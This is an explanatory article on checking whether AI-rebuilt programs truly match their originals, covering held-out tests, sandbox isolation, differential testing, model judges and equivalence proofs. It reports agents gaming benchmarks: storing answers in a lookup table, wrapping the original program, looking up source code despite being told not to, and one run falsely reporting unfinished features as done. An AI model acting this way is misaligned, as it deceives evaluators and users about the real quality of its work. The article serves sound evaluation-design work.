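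| Recalling published source code from training | A screen for memorised programs | The model remembers the design but not the exact text |
| Interfering with the scoring | Scoring outside the agent's sandbox | The scoring system has a fault that nobody has found |

### Stored answers and held-out tests

An agent in MirrorCode could store the inputs and answers from the tests it can see, but Epoch AI holds out 34% of the tests on average. A program made only of stored answers would pass the visible 66% and fail the rest. It would fail MirrorCode, which requires a program to pass every test, but a benchmark that reported the share of tests passed would give this useless program 66%.

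Held-out tests are less effective if an agent writes a mostly genuine program and stores answers only for one awkward feature. If three tests cover that feature and the grader holds out each with a probability of 34%, there is about a 29% chance (0.66³) that all three are visible and the stored answers pass. With six tests, the chance falls to about 8%. ProgramBench hides all its tests, so the agent has no known answers to store, but it also has less help finding honest mistakes.

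*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which the task was to write a C compiler, with 46 visible tests and 299 held-out ones. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing C compiler on the machine, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

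Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure that managed the agent's attempts chose the table instead because it did better on the visible tests. The held-out tests revealed the shortcut only after the procedure had discarded the better program.

### Keeping the original out of reach

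In early ProgramBench trials, agents occasionally submitted a wrapper, a short script that passes every command to the original program. ProgramBench and MirrorCode grade submissions without the original present, so a wrapper doesn't work. The grader should also remove other programs that do the same job, since an agent told to write a C compiler could otherwise submit a script that calls GCC.

Source code can also remain on the agent's machine by mistake. Yang and colleagues at first built each original program in the container the agent would use, then had a model write a script to delete the source code. The scripts often missed build files and caches that revealed how the program worked. ProgramBench now builds the program in a separate container, carries over only the executable, and replaces the project's edit history with a single anonymous entry.

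SWE-bench had a similar leak. Some agents found a later version of the project in which the developers had already fixed the bug, and submitted that fix. SWE-bench closed this loophole in October 2025, and Yang and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of solutions in each of the 20 most recent submissions had used it.

Because leaks like these are easy to miss, *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that evaluators can't support a claim that an agent was isolated unless they record whether the isolation held. In practice, this means logging the agent's access attempts as well as blocking them.

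Preventing agents from interfering with scoring calls for the same kind of separation. Epoch AI told agents to cheat, and they failed to defeat MirrorCode's separate scoring, but a more capable agent might find a flaw that they missed.

### ProgramBench's open-internet trial

Before cutting off the internet, Yang and colleagues gave four models unrestricted access, told them not to look up the source code, and checked for cheating afterwards. Nine AI judges, three copies each of three language models, read the commands from every run. A task counted as cheating if at least five judges found that the agent had looked up the source code or wrapped the original program.

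| Model | Tasks flagged for cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT 5 mini | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% |

Looking up source code made up 79% to 95% of the three stronger models' violations. Agents copied projects from GitHub and also obtained the code through package managers, which download software libraries. They did this even though they had been told not to cheat. The percentages don't measure how many extra tests the agents passed by cheating, and newer models may behave differently.

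The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the stronger models' tasks. If a single dissenting vote counts as disagreement, even accurate judges would disagree often. Nine judges who each made independent mistakes on 5% of tasks would disagree on about 37% of them (1 − 0.95⁹). But Opus 4.6 had many tasks where the vote was so close that one judge could change the verdict.

Many of the judges' disagreements were about the rules. While rebuilding a program called handlr, Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of libraries that handlr uses, but not of handlr itself. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. On another task, the same model read the project's public documentation online, which four judges called cheating and five did not.

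*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) gives its AI judge a useful rule for such cases, which is to ask whether the agent got the answer from the internet or only the knowledge needed to work it out. This rule would probably permit what the agent did in the handlr case, although judges could still disagree about how much help amounts to an answer. Blocking internet access avoids that disagreement, but it also denies agents the manuals that a programmer would normally consult.

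### Source code remembered from training

A model without internet access can still use what it learned in training. MirrorCode and ProgramBench both use open-source programs, so models have probably seen much of the original code. Recalling that code breaks no rule, and for someone who just wants a copy of the program, it may be as useful as any other knowledge. But a benchmark score that depends on recall would be a poor measure of how well the model could rebuild an unpublished program.

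Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. AI agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI reasonably concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results but may have contributed to them. Measuring how much memorisation helps would require comparing success rates on memorised and unmemorised programs of similar difficulty.

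Epoch AI also keeps three of its 25 programs private, which makes it harder to train a model on those tasks. A model may still have memorized a program's source code if that code is public.

Another check is to compare the candidate's code with the original's. *RecreationWorld* (2026) looked for identical text and found only short matches, which makes large-scale copying unlikely. It acknowledges that this method misses remembered code if the model has renamed variables or rearranged steps. *SWE Atlas* (2026) also found that passing solutions differed from the developers' own, but warns that this doesn't prove the models had memorised nothing.

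Yang and colleagues' experiment with a different programming language had mixed results, which are hard to interpret as a test of recall. The share of programs written in Python rose from 36% to 51%, and a model may be better at Python than at the language it would otherwise have used. A model can also reproduce a memorized design in another language.

### Where cheating begins

An agent can pass the visible tests with a poor program without having cheated. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts writing code to return the known answers and editing the tests as cheating. It does not count merely reading the test files, or writing a solution that may not work in general but shows no sign of being aimed at the tests.

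Isolation and separate scoring help against cheating, but they don't help when a program written without cheating covers only what the tests check. Held-out tests can help with both problems if they also check behavior that the original tests don't.

SpecBench's held-out tests do this by combining features. Its 30 tasks range from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel, with an average of 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately. A held-out test may require all three in one query. Zhao and colleagues calculate:

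gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the held-out ones. Some database programs passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The gap between the two pass rates also tended to be larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

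Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of "reward hacking", meaning that an agent raises its score without doing what the user wanted, but that name is misleading for most of what they found. They say the database failures weren't deliberate and that deliberate exploits were rare. Combining features is also harder than handling them one at a time, so an honest programmer's code could easily show a gap too.

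Anthropic's Claude models wrote a C compiler without using SpecBench's tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, so the 14.5-point gap can't come from fitting the visible tests. Nearly all of the gap came from accepting invalid C programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The tests used to develop the compiler contained only valid programs.

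An obvious remedy is to show agents some tests that combine features. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. The fall on the database task is limited evidence of improvement. It amounts to about three tests, since the task has only 11 held-out tests, and a gap can also shrink because the visible tests have become harder to pass.

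### A working demo without a working library

Even held-out tests can miss the problem if they run the wrong part of what the agent delivers. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table that lets users of a web page sort rows and resize columns. The original used React, a framework for building web pages, and the new version had to use another framework, Angular. The agents had to deliver a library that other programmers could build into their own pages.

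A library does nothing visible until a page uses it, so the 222 tests ran on a small demo page. One agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, and each made three attempts under three levels of access to the tests. An agent with access could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code. The researchers also inspected four parts of each library: selecting, sorting, resizing and moving around the table.

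| Access to the tests | Claude's scores | GPT's scores | Runs with a missing or unused library part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Access, with a warning not to treat the tests as the goal | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Access, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

Without access to the tests, the agents wrote genuine but unfinished libraries. With access, they nearly always got almost full marks, but in seven of the 12 runs they put some of the working code in the demo page, and the matching part of the library was either missing or unused by the demo. The agent that scored 161 despite having access never ran the tests, and all four parts of its library were in use.

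The study covers one task and 18 runs, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It also cannot show that the warning helped, because it is so small and the researchers changed other instructions at the same time.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz say that the agents weren't cheating, because the tests were fair and the tested behaviour was real. The agents didn't cheat on the tests, but they did ignore an explicit instruction to write reusable parts. One GPT run produced a single 1,758-line file with no library, and its closing message listed sorting, selection and resizing as finished.

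The false message may have been a mistake. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found that coding agents were right only 53% of the time when judging whether an implementation was correct. But noticing that a library doesn't exist should be much easier than finding a subtle bug in one.

The demo worked, so more held-out tests on the demo page wouldn't have exposed the missing libraries. The researchers confirmed the problem by disabling parts of the libraries and running the tests again. With resizing disabled in one GPT library, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the demo wasn't using that code. When they made the same change to a Claude library that the demo did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed.

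A grader can avoid the problem by supplying the demo page and connecting it to the agent's library. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz did this for the six runs without access, whose agents had written no demo. They had to write a separate connection for each library because every agent had organised its library differently. A benchmark could specify how other programs must call the library, so that one demo works for every candidate, but agents would then have less freedom in designing the library.

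## Looking for differences the tests missed

After a candidate passes every test, the grader can keep comparing it with the reference program on new inputs to look for a counterexample, an allowed input on which their outputs differ. If the search finds none, the strength of the evidence that the programs are equivalent depends on how thorough the search was. For some programs, a proof can rule out counterexamples.

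### Differential testing

The cheapest way to search is differential testing, which runs both programs on a large number of generated inputs:

1. Generate an input that the task allows.
2. Run both programs on it under the same settings.
3. Compare the outputs.
4. If they match, return to step 1. If they differ, repeat the run to rule out a random failure, then save the input.

A computer can often try thousands of inputs in minutes. For the averaging tool, a generator that makes lists of one to ten numbers will almost certainly expose the rounding error within 1,000 inputs. The first input to expose it might be `3 14 8 60 22 9 41 0`, for which the reference prints `19.62` and the candidate prints `19.63`. The grader can then make the numbers smaller as long as the outputs still differ, which could lead to a clearer example, `0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1`. The grader saves this input as a permanent test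 for later candidates.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used this method to check AI refactorings. (Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs.) They asked six language models, including GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, to simplify or speed up 364 Python functions and programs, which produced 4,368 refactorings. They excluded those that timed out or failed to compile and compared the other 3,538 with the originals, using 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each whole program. They counted a refactoring as non-equivalent if its output differed from the original's on even one input.

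Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the refactorings were non-equivalent, even though the instructions told the models to return the original code if they couldn't change it safely. About 22% of these had passed all of the benchmark's own tests:

| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Non-equivalent refactorings | Of these, passed every existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 333 of 1,507 (22%) | 69 (21%) |
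| MBPP | 3.0 | 194 of 766 (25%) | 42 (22%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 406 of 1,265 (32%) | 91 (22%) |

APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, but its tests missed about the same share. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests are redundant. Another possible reason is that APPS consists of whole programs, which have more places where a mistake can go unnoticed.

Altogether, 202 non-equivalent refactorings passed the existing tests. If the 2,605 refactorings with no known difference passed too, about 7% of all passing refactorings were wrong. The true share could be higher, because 1,000 inputs can miss a rare fault. The models are fairly old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

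### Making inputs that the program accepts

The first step is usually the difficult one, because a fuzzer produces random bytes that most programs would reject. In the refactoring study, GPT-4 worked out which inputs each program allows, and people checked its answers. Dristi and Dwyer later automated this step in DIFUZZI, the tool whose similarity score appeared earlier.

DIFUZZI gives a language model the reference program and at least one example input, and the model writes a generator that turns random bytes into valid inputs. For a binary search, which looks up a number in a sorted list, the generator makes sorted lists of whole numbers with no repeats. It sometimes picks the number to look up from the list and sometimes makes one up, so the search can succeed or fail.

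The tool then makes three checks:

- The generator must compile and have the expected form.
- It must turn 100 random strings of bytes into inputs without crashing or running out of time.
- The reference must run normally on all of those inputs.

If a check fails, the tool sends the errors to the model for another try, stopping after three attempts. Once a generator passes, a fuzzer keeps changing the bytes, guided by which parts of the two programs each input runs. By default, the fuzzer stops after 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds.

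Only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made a reference program fail in Dristi and Dwyer's experiments, but a program can run normally on an input that the task forbids. For example, a binary search given an unsorted list usually returns an answer without an error, and two correct versions may return different answers. The third check also removes generators that produce inputs the reference is supposed to reject, so DIFUZZI hardly tests how a candidate handles errors. It compares only returned values and printed text, so it would miss a candidate that wrote the wrong data to a file.

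### Inputs written by a model that reads the code

A random input generator may take a long time to find a fault that depends on one particular value. A language model given both programs might detect that one uses `<` where the other uses `<=`, and test the boundary value immediately.

Allamanis and Yin (2025) built PROBEGEN on this idea in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*. (It is unrelated to PROBE, the tool for SWE-bench.) A model reads the code of both programs and writes inputs. The system runs both programs on those inputs and returns the outputs to the model, which uses them to choose its next inputs. The main experiment used up to 21 model calls per candidate. The system counts only differences that appear when the programs run, so the model can waste calls but can't invent a difference.

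Allamanis and Yin tried PROBEGEN on about 10,000 AI-written solutions to a set of Python problems called LBPP. It found a counterexample for 24.3% of the solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the researchers inspected a sample and judged 77.1% of the counterexamples to be genuine, which lowers the 24.3% to an estimated 18.7%. This figure measures how much the tests missed, but it is a poor guide to how often AI-written code is wrong, because the researchers had told models to write as, for example, a "tired" or "incompetent" programmer to get a wide variety of mistakes.

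The other counterexamples were real differences that didn't matter. Some inputs, such as a negative number of students, broke an unstated rule of the task. In other cases, both programs returned the right items but in different orders, and the task hadn't specified which to use. PROBEGEN already uses a second model to filter out such cases, and without this filter it would have rejected about 43% of the passing solutions.

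Even people can disagree about these cases. Two functions meant to count occurrences of a piece of text, regardless of capital letters, gave different answers for Greek text because the letter sigma has two lower-case forms. Allamanis and Yin say the difference might be irrelevant in a student exercise but important in software for several countries.

PROBEGEN also missed faults that ordinary tests caught. Allamanis and Yin report that the benchmark's tests rejected 12.5% of the solutions for which PROBEGEN found no counterexample, though their detailed figures imply about 15%. They sensibly recommend running PROBEGEN only on solutions that have already passed the tests, since model calls cost much more than running a test suite.

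### Tests generated from both programs

Tests built from the reference can miss a special case that only the candidate has. Suppose a candidate version of the averaging tool saves time on long lists by averaging only the first 1,000 numbers. The reference has no such limit, so someone writing tests from its code has no reason to try a longer list. Someone writing tests from the candidate's code would see the limit and try 1,001 numbers.

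Two-way testing therefore generates inputs from each program and runs both programs on all of them. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, use it to check whether a model still writes an equivalent program after somebody rewords the request. If T₁ is the set of inputs generated from the reference and T₂ is the set generated from the candidate, the candidate passes only if

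R(x) = C(x) for every x in T₁ or T₂

A test generated from the candidate may record the candidate's output as the expected result. If the reference's output differs, the reference fails the test. This still counts against the candidate, because the reference defines the right answer.

Some added behaviour is harmless, such as a `--median` option that the candidate offers and the reference rejects. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (*Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, 2026) call such additions "extensions" and point out that comparing two programs can't show whether an extension is an improvement. Somebody has to look at what the task asked for to tell a useful extra option from a secret password that unlocks every account.

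Two-way testing also makes scores harder to compare, because each candidate is tested on a different set of inputs. A benchmark could avoid this by pooling the inputs generated from all the candidates and running every candidate on all of them.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

A grader can also ask a language model whether two programs are equivalent. This works even if the grader cannot run the programs, but the answer may be wrong.

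*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them labelled equivalent. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 78.0% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The top scores in the two hardest of the six categories were 62.3% and 68.8%.

Some of the apparent mistakes came from wrong labels in the benchmark. Kachroo and colleagues later checked the 1,200 Python pairs and found counterexamples for 216 that EquiBench had labelled equivalent. In one pair, the first program checks that the numbers in a list come in pairs, while the second also checks which numbers they are. Given `0 0 2 2`, the first prints 4 and the second prints 0. Nearly all the checked pairs of this kind came from programming contests that had accepted both programs. With 216 wrong labels, even a perfect judge could have scored at most 91% on EquiBench.

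More recent results are mixed. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on human-written contest programs in C++, Java and Python in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*. The best model, o4-mini, wrongly accepted 5.5% of non-equivalent pairs on the easiest problems and 33.3% on the hardest. When they asked it about 900 pairs three times each, its answer changed on 18% of them.

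They also gave 81 pairs that o4-mini kept getting wrong to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models missed 24 of them. This is weak evidence of the newer models' overall accuracy, because the pairs were chosen for being hard for o4-mini. Some answers marked wrong may also have been right, since the researchers found problems with the labels of 17 of the 72 pairs they examined closely.

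Accuracy on an evenly balanced benchmark doesn't show how often a judge wrongly answers "equivalent", which a grader looking for false passes needs to know. Mistral-7B-Instruct was useless for finding false passes because it called almost every pair equivalent. It was right about nearly all the equivalent pairs and at most 3% of the others.

Dristi and Dwyer compared DIFUZZI with three model judges on pairs of independently written programs known to differ. DIFUZZI found 92% of the differences, and the judges found 51% to 82%. The researchers also asked the judges for inputs that would show the difference, and 11% to 86% of those inputs did, depending on the model. If the programs can run, it therefore makes sense to ask a judge for a counterexample and run both programs on it.

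### Combining a model's analysis with execution

Kachroo and colleagues' tool, FEAGENT, is meant for programs that a grader cannot run, perhaps because they need obsolete hardware or are unsafe. It first maps each program's structure, such as which functions call each other and where data goes. A language model then uses this map to propose inputs that might make the programs behave differently. Two other model instances each predict what one program will do, without access to the other program or prediction, because a judge given both programs may assume that they agree and interpret the code accordingly. Fixed rules compare the predictions and return "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "unclear".

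The researchers tested FEAGENT with Claude Opus 4.6 on programs they could run. It disputed 230 of EquiBench's labels, and running the programs confirmed 216 of the disputes. They also used it to compare 331 AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests with the developers' patches. It flagged 109 as different, and execution confirmed 94. Execution therefore did not confirm about 6% of the disputes in the first experiment and 14% of the flagged patches in the second.

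One confirmed difference was in a Django patch that cleared a cache, a store of temporary data. Both versions returned the same value, but the AI's version cleared the cache for only the default database. A grader that compared only returned values would have missed this.

Kachroo and colleagues did not check the cases that FEAGENT did not flag, so the number of differences it missed is unknown. As in the earlier studies of SWE-bench patches, a patch can differ from the developers' patch without being wrong.

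*MATCHFIXAGENT* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) checks translations between programming languages. A model makes six separate comparisons of the original function and its translation, on points such as error handling and library calls. A coding agent then writes and runs tests in both languages, and another agent gives the verdict. The tool reached a verdict on 99.2% of 2,219 function pairs from 24 projects, compared with 71.6% for older tools. It took about five minutes and $1.22 per pair.

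MatchFixAgent disagreed with the older tools on 27.2% of the pairs for which both gave a verdict. People examined 145 of these disagreements and found MatchFixAgent right in 60.7% of them. If the sample is typical, at least 11% of its verdicts on those pairs were wrong, even if all the verdicts on which it agreed with the older tools were right. Results also varied a lot between projects. On the RustRepoTrans benchmark, MatchFixAgent was right in only 12.5% of the disagreements examined.

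Ibrahimzada and colleagues credit much of MatchFixAgent's performance to its separate analyses and tests, because a single agent without them scored 42.3 percentage points lower. But they measured this on pairs where MatchFixAgent and the older tools had agreed, and counted that shared verdict as correct, which guaranteed MatchFixAgent a score of 100%. On the 145 disputed pairs, the single agent was right about 51% of the time. The separate steps probably help, but by less than 42.3 points.

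### What a proof of equivalence establishes

An equivalence checker tries to prove that two programs match on every allowed input, so it can cover untested inputs. Suppose the reference adds the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop, while the candidate returns n(n + 1)/2. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true after every round of the loop. In this case, it is that the total after i rounds is i(i + 1)/2.

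- Before the first round, i and the total are both 0, so the invariant is true.
- If it is true after i rounds, the next round adds i + 1. The total becomes i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so the invariant is still true.
- When the loop stops, i equals n, so the reference returns n(n + 1)/2 as well.

This proof assumes exact arithmetic. Many languages store a whole number in 32 bits by default, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. For n = 50,000, the right answer is 1,250,025,000, which fits. But the candidate first calculates n(n + 1), which is 2,500,050,000 and does not fit, so it can return a wrong answer. For such a language, the proof is valid only if the task limits n to 46,340 or less. Any proof of equivalence depends on whether the checker accurately models the language, the libraries and the allowed inputs.

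Automatic proof works best on short programs with simple effects. EquiBench includes program pairs made by a superoptimizer, a tool that searches for faster versions of short pieces of assembly code. In one pair, a single processor instruction replaces a loop that counts the 1s in a binary number. The tool uses tests to discard wrong versions quickly, then tries to prove that a remaining version is equivalent to the original. The programs in these pairs average 14 lines, far fewer than FFmpeg has. Loops, shared memory and outside libraries all make proofs harder. If a checker fails to find a proof, the candidate may still be equivalent, because no procedure can prove every equivalent pair.

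AI models can now write many of the proofs. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages designed for the study. For each pair, a model had to divide both programs into matching parts and state what is true before and after each part. Software then checked each step and whether the steps combined into a complete proof. It accepted 56.4% of the proofs at first and 80% once the models could revise them using its feedback. The two strongest models each exceeded 97%.

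The study also shows that a convincing explanation can be wrong even when its conclusion is right. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged that two versions of a program for drawing the Mandelbrot set were equivalent. The original resets the variables x and y at the end of each pixel, and the faster version resets them at the start of the next. Opus wrote that x and y always match across the two versions when the main loop repeats, but in one run they were 0 and 0 in the original and 5 and 0 in the faster version. When Opus had to write a proof that software could check, it found a correct invariant that allowed the two versions' values to differ between pixels.

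A model could also leave steps of its proof as assumptions, for itself or a solver (a program that decides whether logical formulas hold) to check. On 146 tasks where GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna both produced accepted proofs, assumptions covered 7% of the program statements in Sol's proofs and 77% in Luna's. The models approved 27 of 411 claims that the solver showed to be false. A grader should therefore have a solver check the assumptions rather than rely on the model that made them.

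### Matching a specification or matching the reference

Formal verification often proves that a program satisfies a specification, a precise description of acceptable output, rather than that it is equivalent to a reference program. The specification for the averaging tool might require a two-decimal number within 0.005 of the true mean. For a mean of 0.125, both `0.12` and `0.13` satisfy it. A checker could therefore prove that the candidate meets this specification even though it isn't equivalent to the reference.

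A weak specification can even allow a useless program. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a binary search whose specification requires only that the result be −1 or a valid position in the list. A program that always returns −1 satisfies this without searching.

They propose proving the match in both directions. One proof shows that the code always does what the specification requires, and the other shows that the specification allows only the output that the code gives. The weak binary-search specification fails the second check because it allows many outputs for the same input. When they tried this on 50 examples written by experts, 14 failed, including five that earlier researchers had found faulty.

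Passing both checks doesn't show that the program does what the user wanted, because the code and the specification can share a mistake. If the candidate program and its specification both round halves up, they match each other but disagree with the reference. Zeng and colleagues found that when GPT-5's code and specification matched, they often solved a simpler problem than the one it had been given, so they translate each specification back into ordinary language for the user to check.

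Proving a match with the reference avoids this problem if the aim is an exact replacement, but it requires the candidate to reproduce the reference's bugs. A specification is the better standard if the new program should fix them.

### Choosing which checks to add

An extra check is worthwhile if the false passes it prevents would cost more than the check does:

p × q × L > K

Here p is the share of passing candidates that are wrong, q is the share of those wrong candidates that the check catches, L is the cost of one false pass, and K is the cost of checking one candidate. If 7% of passing candidates are wrong, as in the rough estimate for refactorings, and a $1.22 check catches half of them, the check pays for itself when a false pass costs more than about $35. K should also include the time people spend investigating false alarms, which may cost more than the computing.

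In practice, a grader can proceed as follows:

1. Run differential testing on every candidate that passes the tests, if both programs can run and somebody can build a generator. At about a minute of computing per candidate, it is worth doing even when mistakes are cheap.
2. If a false pass would cost hours of repair work or change a published result, have a model write further inputs after reading both programs, and run both programs on them.
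3. If a false pass could destroy data, lose a lot of money or injure someone, try to prove the equivalence of the small parts where a mistake would do the most damage. Keep testing the whole program, because the parts can be correct and still be connected wrongly.
4. If one of the programs cannot run, use a model's predictions to decide what a person should examine. A verdict of "equivalent" from a model alone is too weak to justify accepting a candidate when mistakes are expensive.

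Whenever a check finds a counterexample, someone should confirm that the task allows the input and that the difference matters. The grader can then add the input to the test suite and rerun all the earlier candidates, since others may have the same fault. When comparing models, the grader should search equally hard for faults in every model's programs, or the models examined most closely will look worse.
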